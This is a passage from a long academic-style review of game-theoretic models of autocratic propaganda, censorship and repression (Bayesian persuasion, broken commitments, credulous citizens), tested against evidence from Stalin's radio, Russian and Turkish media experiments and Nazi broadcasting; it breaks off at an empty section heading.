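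Stalin's police mostly used crude labels of this kind, based on broad ethnic and social categories, and moved hundreds of thousands of people from places where they were a political threat to distant regions. Gitmez and Sonin note that a milder form exists in democracies, where politicians sometimes choose policies that drive hostile voters out of the district. An autocrat who lets his critics emigrate gets much the same result without having to identify them, since they choose to leave.

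### Diversity and coercion

In Gitmez and colleagues' model, propaganda works less well in a diverse society, so the regime relies more on repression and can gain from making society less diverse. This qualifies the good news in Molavi and Gitmez's theorem, because citizens who disagree may get more repression along with more honest media.

The two monolithic societies compared earlier show how this could happen. In both, citizens share the ruler's prior of 0.4 and differ in their costs. Suppose the ruler needs 60 percent support on average. Propaganda alone cannot get him that in either society, so he uses the lightest punishment that will.

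| Thresholds | σ0 with no punishment | Punishment needed | σ0 with that punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3,3) | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Beta(2,2) | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

Without force, the ruler of the more diverse Beta(2,2) society lies a little less than the other ruler, as the theorem implies. But he is also further from the 60 percent support he needs, so he has to punish opposition more heavily, and the heavier punishment then lets him lie more than the other ruler. Diversity no longer protects citizens from distorted news, and they also face more coercion. This ranking depends on the ruler needing a fixed level of support. If he instead balanced support against the expense of repression, the comparison would also depend on how quickly that expense rises.

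The gain from reducing diversity is easier to see. Without force, this ruler gets 45 percent support from the Beta(2,2) society, but would get 80 percent if everyone had a threshold of 0.5. Purging sceptics is a poor way to reduce diversity, though. In the example above, it raised the average prior from 0.50 to 0.53 and left the spread of opinion almost unchanged.

### When violence spoils the message

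Guriev and Treisman argue that propaganda mainly replaces violence, because open brutality would damage the ruler's reputation for competence. In Gitmez and Sonin's account, punishment does not damage the ruler's reputation, because citizens learn nothing about him from his use of it.

Which view is right depends on how much using force damages the ruler's reputation. In the table for identical citizens, a punishment of 0.1 raised support from 50 to 57 percent. If seeing protesters beaten also lowered the shared prior from 0.4 to 0.35, support would be 0.35/0.7, or 50 percent, so he would gain nothing. A larger drop would leave him worse off than if he had not used force. The view that force and propaganda replace each other therefore seems most plausible for rulers with good reputations and for violence that people can see. A quiet arrest of someone most viewers have never heard of could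 still work as Gitmez and Sonin describe.

Some regimes have recently increased both repression and control of the media. After the protests of 2020, the government of Belarus arrested more than 30,000 people within a year. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian government closed independent outlets and arrested thousands of people or forced them abroad. Gitmez and Sonin cite these cases in support of their theory, but a frightened ruler might use every tool he has even if none of them made the others more effective. Lamberova and Sonin (2023), who studied Russia's response to COVID-19, also conclude that repressing the most sceptical people lets a regime send more propaganda to everyone else.

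### Why some state news never varies

Some state media praise the ruler every night, even though a station that always praises him persuades nobody. *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives Russian state media's coverage of the conflict in Ukraine as an example, and explains such coverage by adding censorship and force to the model.

In one model, independent media would report bad news whenever the ruler is incompetent, but the government blocks some of the reports. It can also pay to mobilise the police, which forces everybody to support it. It must decide whether to do this knowing only what the public knows, because censorship hides information from the government too. For example, journalists who are too frightened to write a story don't send it to the ministry either.

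Suppose the prior is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. If the government blocks two thirds of the bad stories, a citizen who hears no bad news believes in the ruler with probability 0.5, just enough for her to support him. The calculation is the same as for the ruler's station in the first example, with censorship in place of lying. The other third of the bad stories get out, which happens 20 percent of the time overall, and the government then uses the police to make citizens comply. Censorship and force together secure everyone's support, so television can't add any, and the ruler loses nothing by having it praise him every night.

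The government would do worse if it blocked more stories. If it blocked 90 percent of bad stories, silence would leave belief at 0.43, and television would have to report bad news in 14 percent of cases for its good news to bring viewers back up to 0.5. In those 14 percent of cases, citizens would refuse their support with no police in the streets. If mobilising the police is as bad for the government as losing 30 points of support, the government gets the equivalent of 94 percent support when it blocks two thirds of bad stories and 84 percent when it blocks 90 percent.

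In this model the government uses force only when censorship fails, and how often that happens depends on its prior reputation. If that reputation falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the government has to let more bad stories through so that people still trust it when no bad news appears, and it uses force 40 percent of the time instead of 20 percent. How much the government loses by using force does not change these rates. New technology can also lead to more repression. If the censors could block only half of the bad stories, a government with a prior reputation of 0.4 would use force 30 percent of the time until the censors caught up.

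The explanation requires skilful censors, because in another version of the model, Gehlbach and colleagues find that television does inform people when the government makes mistakes in what it blocks. The same one-sided broadcasts would also fit a simpler explanation, that some viewers believe whatever they hear.

### What fear hides from the ruler

Force can also leave a ruler ignorant of what people think. In December 1989 the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest, expecting cheers from a crowd that party officials had gathered, and was visibly shocked when it jeered. He was dead within days. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to introduce the old problem that a ruler learns less from people's applause when they are more frightened.

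Suppose a ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular. Citizens always support a popular ruler in public, but fear makes them support an unpopular one half the time too. Public support then raises the chance that he is popular only to 57 percent. His opponents can make the same calculation and may challenge him despite that support. He has to decide whether to mobilise the police against a threat that may not exist or rely on support that may be insincere.

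Winning an election that he partly controls can deter a ruler's opponents if they find the win believable. So a ruler who manages elections can build a more frightening state than he otherwise would, as long as building it is neither very easy nor very hard. When it is very easy, managed elections lead him to choose less repression. Gehlbach and colleagues find that information manipulation and force can reinforce or replace each other, depending on how easily the regime can expand its police.

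### Radio under Stalin

Historical evidence on this question is hard to get because governments tend to put transmitters where they already expect trouble. *Transmitting Terror* (Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth, 2026) addresses this problem by using natural variation in longwave radio reception. Longwave signals travel along the ground and weaken faster over some soils and rocks than others, so two similar places can receive the same broadcast at very different strengths. The paper predicts signal strength in each of 717 Soviet counties from 1920 to 1940 and compares it with records of political arrests.

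In 1937, for instance, the neighbouring counties of Kanskii and Krasnoyarskii each had about 94,000 people and were similar distances from Moscow. Kanskii had a much stronger predicted radio signal, and archives record 254 cases of repression there, compared with 64 in Krasnoyarskii. Across the country, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with about 40 percent more arrests and a 20 percent higher chance that the state executed an arrested person. (Elsewhere in the paper, these increases are about a third and 25 percent.) The researchers estimate that radio accounted for 150,000 to 200,000 of the 725,000 executions in the Terror.

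The extra arrests do not seem to have caught more real enemies of the regime. Where the signal was strong, courts released fewer people at sentencing, and after Stalin's death the state cleared more of those it had convicted. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, the regime also purged more than twice as many secret police officers, and about 30 percent fewer people born in the region joined the force.

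In *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, Gehlbach thinks this looks like an important case of complementarity, but he doubts that the people the state later cleared were any less "guilty" than the rest.

The study provides strong evidence that propaganda and force can grow together, but little evidence about the mechanism in Gitmez and Sonin's model, in which punishment makes slanted news more effective. In the study, radio seems to have increased punishment, perhaps because broadcasts about saboteurs encouraged people to denounce their neighbours and showed local officers whom to arrest. The researchers also measured how well people could hear the radio, which carried a single state programme everywhere, but not how far the programme was from the truth. An informational autocrat, who wants to look competent and humane, might use radio quite differently from Stalin.

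### Keeping the public split

A ruler may instead try to change what people want. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) asks what distribution of opinion a governing elite would choose if it could change opinion at a cost and AI were lowering that cost.

In Kunievsky's model, the elite needs a majority to carry out whichever of two policies it prefers, and its preference can change from one period to the next. Opinion stays where it is unless somebody pays to move it, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or pushes it closer to an even split.

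Suppose 80 percent of the public supports the policy the elite wants today, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy tomorrow. Getting its way in any period is worth 1 to the elite, and moving a share x of the public costs 10x². If the elite does nothing today and then changes its mind, it will have to move 30 percent of the public to reach half, at a cost of 0.9, so its expected cost is 0.45. If it instead spends 0.1 today to lower support to 70 percent, changing its mind will cost only 0.4 tomorrow. Its expected total cost is then 0.3, so the elite does better by shrinking the majority that agrees with it.

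If persuasion costs twice as much, 20x², the same elite leaves opinion at 80 percent. Preparing for the chance that it will change its own mind would cost more than it was worth, and if it did want the other policy tomorrow, it would give up on it. Kunievsky argues that by making persuasion cheaper, AI leads elites to shift opinion where they used to leave it alone, and brings the public to an even split sooner.

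A rival can reverse this. Suppose a second elite with opposite aims takes over tomorrow, and persuasion again costs 10x². The rival would find it worthwhile to overturn an 80 percent majority but not an 82 percent one, so today's elite raises support slightly to lock in its policy. If persuasion costs 5x², today's elite has to raise support to about 95 percent, which is still worthwhile. At 3x², even unanimous support would not stop the rival. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, competing elites similarly may preserve a broad consensus when persuasion costs are high, but they drift towards an even split when those costs fall far enough.

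The ruler in Molavi and Gitmez's model always wants citizens to support him, and he gets the most support when they are alike and easily satisfied. If changing opinions were easy, he would lower their thresholds for supporting him and make them more alike. Kunievsky's elite instead wants a divided public, because it expects its own preferences to change. One government could want both, with citizens who agree that the leader is competent but are evenly split over whether to make peace with a neighbour, so that he can choose either policy.

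Kunievsky's model describes a democracy and fits an autocracy less well. A ruler who can punish opposition doesn't need a majority for each change of policy, so he has less reason to spend in advance on being able to change policy later. The model also leaves out how people reason. Its elite can change opinions by spending a set amount, whereas the citizens in the other models know that someone is trying to persuade them and discount what they hear.

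## Do the results survive broken promises and imperfect reasoning?

The theorems about diversity assume that the ruler keeps to his reporting rule once he knows the truth and that citizens update their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. In practice, rulers break promises and people misread evidence. Either failure can weaken the protection that citizens get from disagreeing with one another, and one kind of misreading can make disagreement harmful to them.

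### The temptation to cheat

An incompetent ruler is tempted to order good news when his station is due to report bad news. In the Beta(2,2) society with a prior of 0.4, each secret swap would raise his support from zero to 84.4 percent. In the divided society with density 12(μ − 1/2)², a competent ruler also has a reason to cheat, because each time his own station criticizes him, he loses the 56 percent of citizens who would have supported him only if it had praised him.

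When nothing binds a sender who cares only about how people act, he must do equally well from every message he sends (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin 2022, *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*). Otherwise he would send only the best one, and citizens can work this out. Since the ruler's support rises with belief, all his reports must lead citizens to the same belief, so they carry no information. His support falls from 45 to 35.2 percent in the Beta(2,2) society and from 55 to 49.6 percent in the divided one.

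Two defences of the commitment assumption came up earlier. The ruler can leave daily coverage to editors, and even if he can't, the model sets an upper limit on the support he can win by talking. The second defence is weaker for the theorems about diversity, because they concern how much he lies. A ruler who can't keep a promise gets less support than the upper limit, but he may lie far more than one who can.

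### Counting the good news

Lin and Liu (2022) offer a third defence in *Credible Persuasion*. They suppose that people can see how often a sender sends each message but not how he produces them. An employer, for instance, may know what share of a university's grades are A's without knowing who earned them. They call a reporting rule credible if the sender could not gain by secretly switching to another rule with the same mix of messages.

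Suppose the ruler's station reports on 90 separate matters, such as dams, harvests and hospitals, and he has handled 36 of them well. Under his best rule for the Beta(2,2) society, the station praises him for all 36 and for 12 of the other 54, which makes 48 good reports. If he ordered a 49th, anyone counting would notice. He could still have the station praise a failure in place of a success, but he would gain nothing, because his support depends only on the number of good reports. Lin and Liu show that any rule is credible when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, and they cite Molavi and Gitmez's model as an example.

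The defence fails if the ruler needs support more in one state than in the other. Lin and Liu's example is a used-car seller who wants to sell every car but minds less if a good one goes unsold, since she can keep it. She promises to pass all the good cars and some of the bad ones. Then she secretly fails the good cars and passes an equal number of bad ones, which leaves the share of passes unchanged. Buyers foresee this and buy nothing. A ruler is in the seller's position if he can survive criticism when things are going well but not when they are going badly, which seems plausible. He would want to move his praise to what he had handled worst, and citizens would stop listening.

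Citizens with different priors expect different mixes of news. Molavi and Gitmez acknowledge this in a footnote, where they require only that the ruler's cheating be undetectable to someone who shares his prior. In the example, the ruler's prior is 0.4 and he expects good news 53 percent of the time. A sceptic with a prior of 0.2 expects it 38 percent of the time from the same station. If the ruler's prior is right, she will hear more praise than she was promised even when he keeps to the rule. She may decide that she has underrated him, or she may keep her opinion of him and conclude that the station praises failures 42 percent of the time, when the true figure is 22 percent. So the people whose disagreement is supposed to restrain the ruler are also the most likely to suspect him wrongly of cheating.

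A public record can have a similar effect over time. Best and Quigley, in *Persuasion for the long run*, study a sender who is accurate today only so that people will believe him tomorrow. If the public sees every past message and whether it was true, it often has to punish him for some lies that his own rule allows, because he will report bad news only if lying hurts him later. If the public sees only coarse summary statistics, he can do as well as he would with a binding promise, without being punished. For a ruler, this requires somebody to publish honest statistics about his station's accuracy, which he has strong reason to prevent.

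He might instead commission inquiries and publish only the results he likes. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) considers a sender who may run several studies, hides the ones that disappoint him, and faces an audience that doesn't know how many he ran. He can still do as well as a sender who has to publish everything if he can always run at least one study and the audience can respond to silence in a way he never prefers to the responses he hoped for. Refusing to support the ruler is such a response. But *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that he can't count on doing this well if he would gain more from slanted news than from full honesty and the audience is unsure whether he can run further studies. That uncertainty probably exists under most governments. The argument assumes that he can hide a result but cannot forge one.

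### When the promise sometimes fails

Most rulers can presumably commit to a reporting rule, but only imperfectly. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, the sender announces a rule and then learns the truth. The report usually follows the rule, but sometimes he can overrule it and send whatever he likes. The audience knows how often this happens but not whether it happened for a particular report.

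Let x be the chance that the promise fails. Gitmez and Sonin apply the model to an autocrat whose value function is S-shaped, as in a monolithic society. When he can interfere, he always orders good news. If he announces a lying rate of s, the station therefore praises an incompetent ruler with probability

x + (1 − x)s.

Citizens react to this total and don't care which part of it he announced. He wants the total to equal σ0, his best lying rate when his promise is binding, so he announces

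s = max{(σ0 − x)/(1 − x), 0}.

If x is no greater than σ0, the ruler promises to be more honest than he would like, and his own interference raises the lying rate to σ0. If x is greater than σ0, he promises complete honesty, but the station still lies at rate x, which is more than he wants.

The table applies this to three societies with a prior of 0.4.

| x | Announced rate, Beta(2,2) | True rate, Beta(2,2) | True rate, Beta(3,3) | Support, Beta(2,2) | Support, all thresholds at 0.5 |
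|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 45.0% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 45.0% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 44.7% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 42.4% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 39.5% | 0% |

A ruler facing identical citizens wants to lie two thirds of the time, so he loses nothing if his promise fails half the time. The ruler of the diverse Beta(2,2) society wants to lie only 22 percent of the time, so as promises become less reliable, he is the first who can't commit to as much honesty as he wants. From about x = 0.25, the Beta(2,2) and Beta(3,3) societies get equally dishonest news. Molavi and Gitmez's theorem still holds in a weak sense, since the more diverse society never gets more lies than the other, but diversity no longer protects it because the ruler can't commit to lying less.

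The ruler loses little from this at first. At x = 0.5, his support in the Beta(2,2) society has fallen by 2.6 points, because small departures from his best rule hardly change it. His citizens lose much more. For someone with a cost of 0.5 and a prior of 0.4, the expected gain from the news falls from 0.133 when the promise is binding to 0.05 at x = 0.5. With identical citizens, the ruler loses no support until x passes two thirds. Good news then no longer raises belief to 0.5, and his support drops from 80 percent to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust, and prove that any model with finitely many actions and states where the sender has something to hide will have one at some prior and some level of credibility.

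Distrust can also help the audience. In the paper's main example, a head of state wants a foreign firm to invest and has the central bank report on the economy. If the bank is always independent, she has it publish a vague report, and the firm does no better than it would with no report. If she can overrule the bank one time in three, a vague report no longer persuades the firm to make a large investment, so she commissions a completely honest one. The firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If she can overrule the bank slightly more often, even an honest report isn't convincing enough, and the firm learns nothing. Citizens of a monolithic society don't benefit from distrust in this way, because their ruler's bad news already proves that he is incompetent and he can't make it any more honest.

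A weak promise hurts the ruler much more in a divided society, a case that Lipnowski and colleagues' theorem covers but Gitmez and Sonin's formula does not. The ruler of a divided society relies on good news that amounts to proof, and it cannot be proof if he sometimes orders it himself. In the society with density 12(μ − 1/2)² and a prior of 0.4, a binding promise raises his support from 49.6 percent to 55 percent. If the promise fails one time in twenty, he can get at most 50.4 percent. If it fails more than about one time in fifteen, he does best to tell citizens nothing. In the extreme case where half the citizens have a threshold of 0.01 and half have 0.99, a binding promise gives him almost 70 percent support, and a promise that fails one time in a hundred leaves him with 50 percent.

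This makes the theorem about divided societies the more fragile of the two. It predicts that the most divided publics get almost honest news, but only from a ruler who almost always keeps promises, and that an unreliable ruler gives them no news.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019) model a leader who uses state media to win over a population whose thresholds have a single-peaked distribution, with competence as a matter of degree. Failures of credibility matter most when the truth is bad, since that is when he would most like to overrule his own station. If he had to pay for the station's independence, he would make it fully independent when the news is worse than some cutoff and not independent at all otherwise. Real governments seem to do the opposite, as the Soviet leadership did after the Chernobyl disaster.

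### Citizens who misread the news

Now suppose the ruler keeps his promise but some citizens reason badly. The simplest mistake is to take the news at face value. Credulous citizens support the ruler after any good news, however often the station lies. The rest reason correctly, and their thresholds follow either the Beta(3,3) density or the more diverse Beta(2,2) density. Everyone's prior is 0.4. The table shows the ruler's best σ0.

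| Share who are credulous | Beta(3,3) | Beta(2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1 |

When no citizens are credulous, the ruler of the more diverse Beta(2,2) society lies less than the other ruler, as the theorem implies. When 15 percent are credulous, he lies more. When 20 percent are, he stops trying to persuade the careful citizens and praises himself every night, while the other ruler still admits his failures most of the time. Credulous citizens are equally valuable to both rulers, but careful citizens who disagree with one another are harder to persuade, so the ruler of the more diverse society loses less when he stops trying.

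Propaganda may work without many true believers. In Andrew Little's *Propaganda and Credulity* (2017), citizens want to act as others do. Those who know that the government exaggerates still respond to its propaganda because they expect the credulous to respond. If the wish to act alike is strong enough, they behave exactly like the credulous. Molavi and Gitmez's model leaves out this wish.

Another mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose three channels carry one report from the ruler's office, and citizens think three newsrooms reached the same conclusion independently. If the office lies two thirds of the time in the bad state, one good report multiplies a citizen's odds by 1.5 and raises her belief that the state is good from 0.4 to 0.5. If she counts it three times, her belief rises to 0.69 instead.

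If bad news is still always true, the ruler of the Beta(2,2) society now does best with a σ0 of about 0.53, and his support rises from 45 to 65 percent. In the Beta(3,3) society the best σ0 is 0.57, so the more diverse society still gets slightly more honest news, but in both places the ruler lies more than twice as often as before. With fifty channels he could lie nine times in ten, convince practically everybody each time, and average 94 percent support. Citizens' thresholds would then hardly matter, so their diversity would no longer restrain him. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove more generally, in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, that a sender with an unlimited number of signals can make a receiver who ignores the links between them believe whatever the sender wants. This may be the most realistic threat to the theorem, since a ruler who owns several outlets can easily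 have them repeat each other.

Some errors in reasoning leave the restraint in place. Suppose citizens are stubborn and move only half as far from their prior as Bayes' rule says they should. They need stronger evidence to reach any given belief, so the ruler has to lie less. His best σ0 falls to 0.07 in the Beta(2,2) society and 0.08 in the Beta(3,3) society, and diversity still makes him slightly more honest. The ruler can still find these rules with the concave closure. De Clippel and Zhang (2022) show in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that this method works whenever a person's mistaken belief depends only on her prior and the belief she ought to have. Stubbornness meets this condition, but double counting does not, because the size of the error depends on how many times she heard the report.

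### Promises in the laboratory

Economists have tested several parts of this theory in experiments with paid students. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego 2022), 384 New York University undergraduates played as senders or receivers. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. A red ball corresponds to a competent ruler, the prior is 1/3 and the threshold is 1/2. The sender's best plan is to say "red" about half the time when the ball is blue.

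Each sender first announced how often she would send each message for each colour of ball. In some sessions this plan was binding. In others she then saw the ball and could secretly revise her plan for that colour, and the computer used the revised plan either 20 or 80 percent of the time. The receiver saw only the announced plan and the message. Subjects played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the main analysis uses the last ten.

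When the change took effect 20 percent of the time, senders should have announced that they would lie about three eighths of the blue balls, according to the formula for a broken promise with σ0 = 0.5 and x = 0.2. After seeing a blue ball, they should always have tried to say "red". Fréchette and colleagues measure how informative a plan is by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses of someone who reasons perfectly, so 1 means the plan reveals everything. The announced plans averaged 0.43 and the changed ones 0.02, compared with theoretical values of 0.60 and 0. So senders promised information and then tried to take it back, as the theory says an incompetent ruler would, though they promised less than it predicts. Receivers relied more on the announced plan when it was more binding.

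In other sessions, senders could stay silent but not lie about the colour. Theory predicts the opposite pattern here, because a sender who has seen a red ball wants to reveal it, and receivers should read silence as bad news. The announced plans scored 0.83 and the changed ones 0.99. Simple confusion is unlikely to push behaviour in the predicted direction under both sets of rules, so this is good evidence that people understand what a binding promise is for.

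The amounts senders revealed fit the theory less well. With a fully binding plan, banning lies should make no difference to how much senders reveal, because a sender can achieve with silence what she would otherwise achieve by lying. In practice, senders revealed more when they couldn't lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who act as if their plan were not binding even when it is, a habit they call commitment blindness. When lying is allowed, such a sender says "red" about every ball and persuades nobody who is paying attention. A ruler with the same habit would waste his station by having it praise him every night, which is another possible reason for openly one-sided state news.

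Many receivers did not follow Bayes' rule either, but their errors were systematic, and they responded more to better information. In earlier experiments that Fréchette and colleagues review, receivers were often too trusting when senders could make no promises. When senders could hide information but not lie, receivers were not suspicious enough when senders said nothing. Both findings suggest credulity, the mistake that does most to undo the benefits of diversity, though the subjects were students judging strangers' messages, not people who had watched the same state channel for years.

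The experiment's results support the theory's account of promises and temptation, but they do not show whether a sender becomes more honest when members of her audience disagree with each other. Each sender faced one receiver at a time, and all the receivers in these sessions had the same prior and the same stakes.

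## What does evidence from real autocracies show?

Researchers have often tested whether propaganda affects people differently depending on what they already believe, but they have hardly tested Molavi and Gitmez's prediction that rulers distort the news less where opinion is more dispersed. Evidence that supporters and opponents react differently to a broadcast does not show why the broadcaster chose to be that dishonest.

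### Uneven effects and backlash

The theory implies that news affects people unevenly. Good news that multiplies everybody's odds by 1.5 raises one citizen's belief that the ruler is competent from 0.4 to 0.5, and another's from 0.05 to 0.07. If both have a cost of 0.5, the news wins over only the first. It also widens the gap between their beliefs from 0.35 to 0.43, although both beliefs have risen. So a study could find that propaganda persuades only people who were already sympathetic, or that it drives people further apart, even if every citizen follows Bayes' rule.

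Backlash, where favourable news lowers someone's opinion of the ruler, is harder to explain. Good news multiplies the odds of everyone who knows the reporting rule by σ1/σ0, which is never less than 1, so a rational citizen can react against praise only if she has a different idea of the rule. Suppose she thinks the station praises a competent ruler half the time and an incompetent one 80 percent of the time, because he needs it more. Praise then multiplies her odds by 0.625 and cuts her belief that he is competent from 0.2 to about 0.14. The ruler can't treat her and her neighbours as one audience, because that requires them to agree on what each report means.

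Backlash among firm sceptics would hurt the ruler most in a divided society, where his rare good news has to win them over. In a monolithic society he has already given up on them, so annoying them with praise loses him no support. In the divided society with density 12(μ − 1/2)² and a prior of 0.4, his best station got him 55 percent support. If everyone with a threshold above 0.4 reacted against its good news, the station would get him 45 percent, less than the 49.6 percent he gets by saying nothing.

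### Foreign television and Nazi radio

Russian analogue television reaches into Ukraine, but because of the terrain, some settlements receive it clearly while their neighbours receive nothing. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) uses this difference to study Ukraine's presidential and parliamentary elections of 2014, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea. It combines precinct results with a survey of what people watched, what they thought and how they voted.

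Voters who had previously backed pro-Russian candidates were the most likely to be swayed. People who disliked Russia either did not react or turned further against it. Pro-Russian candidates gained votes overall because the border area had long leaned towards them. The survey suggests that the broadcasts changed attitudes and did not just bring existing sympathisers to the polls.

The viewers in this study were not hearing from their own ruler, and many probably regarded Russia as an enemy. Such viewers could sensibly treat Russian praise for a candidate as a reason to vote against him, so the backlash may come from disagreement about what the praise meant rather than from bad reasoning. The study also measures who could receive the channels, not who watched them.

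Germany offers stronger evidence that broadcasts changed votes, rather than some other feature of the places that received them. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) compares areas with and without access to radio. While the Weimar government controlled the news, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with radio. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the radio began to campaign for him, and by the March election the effect had reversed. A lasting difference between the areas, such as income, could not easily explain a reversal within weeks.

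The antisemitic broadcasts that followed worked where antisemitism had historically been strong but reduced support for the Nazi message where it had been weak, according to the summary in *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* by Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues (2022). This backlash was measured by place, so a town where support fell may have contained people who moved in both directions. People's values may also matter more to how they receive messages of hatred toward a minority than to how they receive claims about a ruler's competence.

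### When independent news helps the ruler

In 2014 the Russian authorities forced TV Rain off the cable networks, and it continued online behind a paywall. By 2016 it was the only independent television channel offering news in Russia. Before that September's parliamentary election, Enikolopov and colleagues gave randomly chosen cities and individuals a free month of access.

In the first of their two experiments, 15 of 42 midsize cities received the free month and an advertising campaign on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Another five received only the free month, which had no effect on viewing. In the 15 cities, views of the channel's web pages rose by 11 percent. The average vote for the ruling party, United Russia, did not change significantly, but it rose in districts where more than 20 percent of registered voters had backed the party in 2011 and fell where fewer than 11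 percent had. The estimates imply a gain of about 3 points in districts at the 20 percent level and a loss of 4 to 5 points in those at the 11 percent level.

These effects look too large for the extra viewing to have caused them. The average city had about 330,000 people, of whom 3,600 visited the channel's website each day. If visits rose as much as page views, there were about 400 more a day, from at most 7,000 different people over the 18-day campaign. A gain of 3 points in a city that size would be roughly 8,000 votes. The advertisements may have had more influence than the channel. They appeared about six times for every registered VKontakte user, and the researchers found hostile comments and heated arguments beneath them.

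In the second experiment, a call centre interviewed 1,211 internet users in 12 of the untreated cities and offered two thirds of them a free subscription. After the election, 483 agreed to a second interview, and about 90 percent of those answered a question about how they had voted. Among people who got news from social media, the offer made those who had planned to vote for United Russia about 33 percentage points more likely to do so, and had little effect on the rest. Among those who relied on traditional media, it cut voting for the party by 25 points, whether or not they had planned to vote for it.

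But only about 14 percent of the people offered a subscription started watching because of it, so even if every new viewer had abandoned United Russia, its vote would have fallen by 14 points, not 25. People may have underreported their viewing, and small samples probably also contributed to the gap. According to *Polarize and Rule* (Enikolopov 2025), the study's entry in a public registry, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect in each group was 16 or 17 points. When a study can reliably detect only large effects, its statistically significant estimates tend to be exaggerated. The entry also dates from more than eight years after the election, so it isn't evidence that the researchers had planned to split people by news source.

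Even if the gains among supporters are real, criticism of the ruler may not have improved anyone's opinion of him. Enikolopov and colleagues suggest that social media let supporters find counterarguments and discuss them with people who agreed, and that the channel's coverage showed supporters that their party might be in trouble. Supporters who learn this have more reason to vote even if they think no better of the party. Molavi and Gitmez's model does not include this reason to vote.

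Baysan (2021), in *Persistent Polarizing Effects of Persuasion*, found a similar split in Turkey. Before the 2017 referendum on weakening the limits on executive power, campaigners went door to door in randomly chosen neighbourhoods with information that the state did not provide. The government lost votes in opposition-leaning neighbourhoods and gained them in government-leaning ones. The split persisted in later elections.

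Molavi and Gitmez cite the TV Rain experiments as a sign that online media could make opinion more dispersed and so make manipulation harder. Enikolopov and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that polarization can make an autocracy more stable by bringing its supporters out to vote. They think this may be why governments like Russia's left online outlets fairly free while keeping tight control of television. It is also unclear whether a channel that pushes people apart makes their opinions more dispersed in the sense of the theorems. People might instead form two camps, and the ruler could then mislead them more.

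### Reading the other side's news in Turkey

The Russian experiments lasted a few weeks, but in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) ran one in Turkey for seven months in 2021 and 2022. They recruited 4,720 people through online advertisements and preregistered the study by publicly filing their plan of analysis. The researchers assigned most people in the treatment groups an outlet from the other political side. Opponents of the ruling party, the AKP, got a pro-government outlet, and its supporters got an anti-government one. Participants followed the outlet on social media, received its headlines weekly through an app and could earn rewards in monthly quizzes on its stories.

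After seven months, pro-government news had made opponents of the government 5 points more likely to say they would vote for the AKP and 6 points less likely to say they would vote for the opposition. They also rated the government's performance higher. Anti-government news made AKP supporters 6 points less likely to say they would vote for the party, but no more likely to say they would vote for the opposition. It also left people less certain how to vote. A year after the study ended, only the pro-government outlets still affected what people thought of the parties.

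The study found a temporary backlash. After four months, people reading pro-government news were somewhat more negative about the AKP than the control group, but by the seventh month they were more positive. A study that ended at four months would have found only the backlash, so experiments that last only days or weeks are harder to interpret.

Bowles and colleagues also classified about 150,000 of the outlets' stories. The pro-government outlets covered a wider range of subjects than the anti-government outlets and ran a larger share of stories slanted against their own side. Participants came to think the pro-government outlets were more informative and entertaining, and somewhat less biased, than they had expected. These findings suit a theory in which news persuades only if it is sometimes unfavourable to the ruler. They fit less well with the assumption that citizens know the reporting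 rule from the start. Regular readers may learn an outlet's slant, but opponents who never read it seem to have overestimated how much it lied, and the experiment corrected their view.

Outside an experiment, nobody rewards opponents for reading pro-government news, so few may read it for long enough to change their minds. People with stronger partisan views also followed their assigned outlets less closely, though the same amount of reading affected them about as much as it affected others. The main results rely on what people said they would do, although participants who read pro-government news also posted less anti-government material on Twitter.

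Some propaganda projects power instead of trying to show that the ruler is competent. *The Diverse Effects of Government Propaganda in Electoral Authoritarian Regimes* reports two preregistered surveys of 6,286 people in Turkey, some of whom watched government videos that project power while others watched films about nature. The government videos gave supporters a stronger sense of belonging and made them more willing to join pro-government activities. They made opponents angrier and more anxious, and seemed to make them less willing to protest.

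Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues, in *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda*, compare these results with surveys in Venezuela and the United States. In Venezuela in 2020 and Turkey in 2022, such propaganda cut opponents' stated willingness to protest by 6 to 7 percentage points. The effect disappeared during Turkey's 2023 election campaign, and in the United States, during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, the propaganda made opponents more willing to protest. These findings are consistent with Bayes' rule. A threatening video can deter a citizen without changing her opinion of the ruler's competence, because it reminds her what she might lose by opposing him. In the theory, that lowers her threshold, as a punishment does.

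### Who believes that the press is free?

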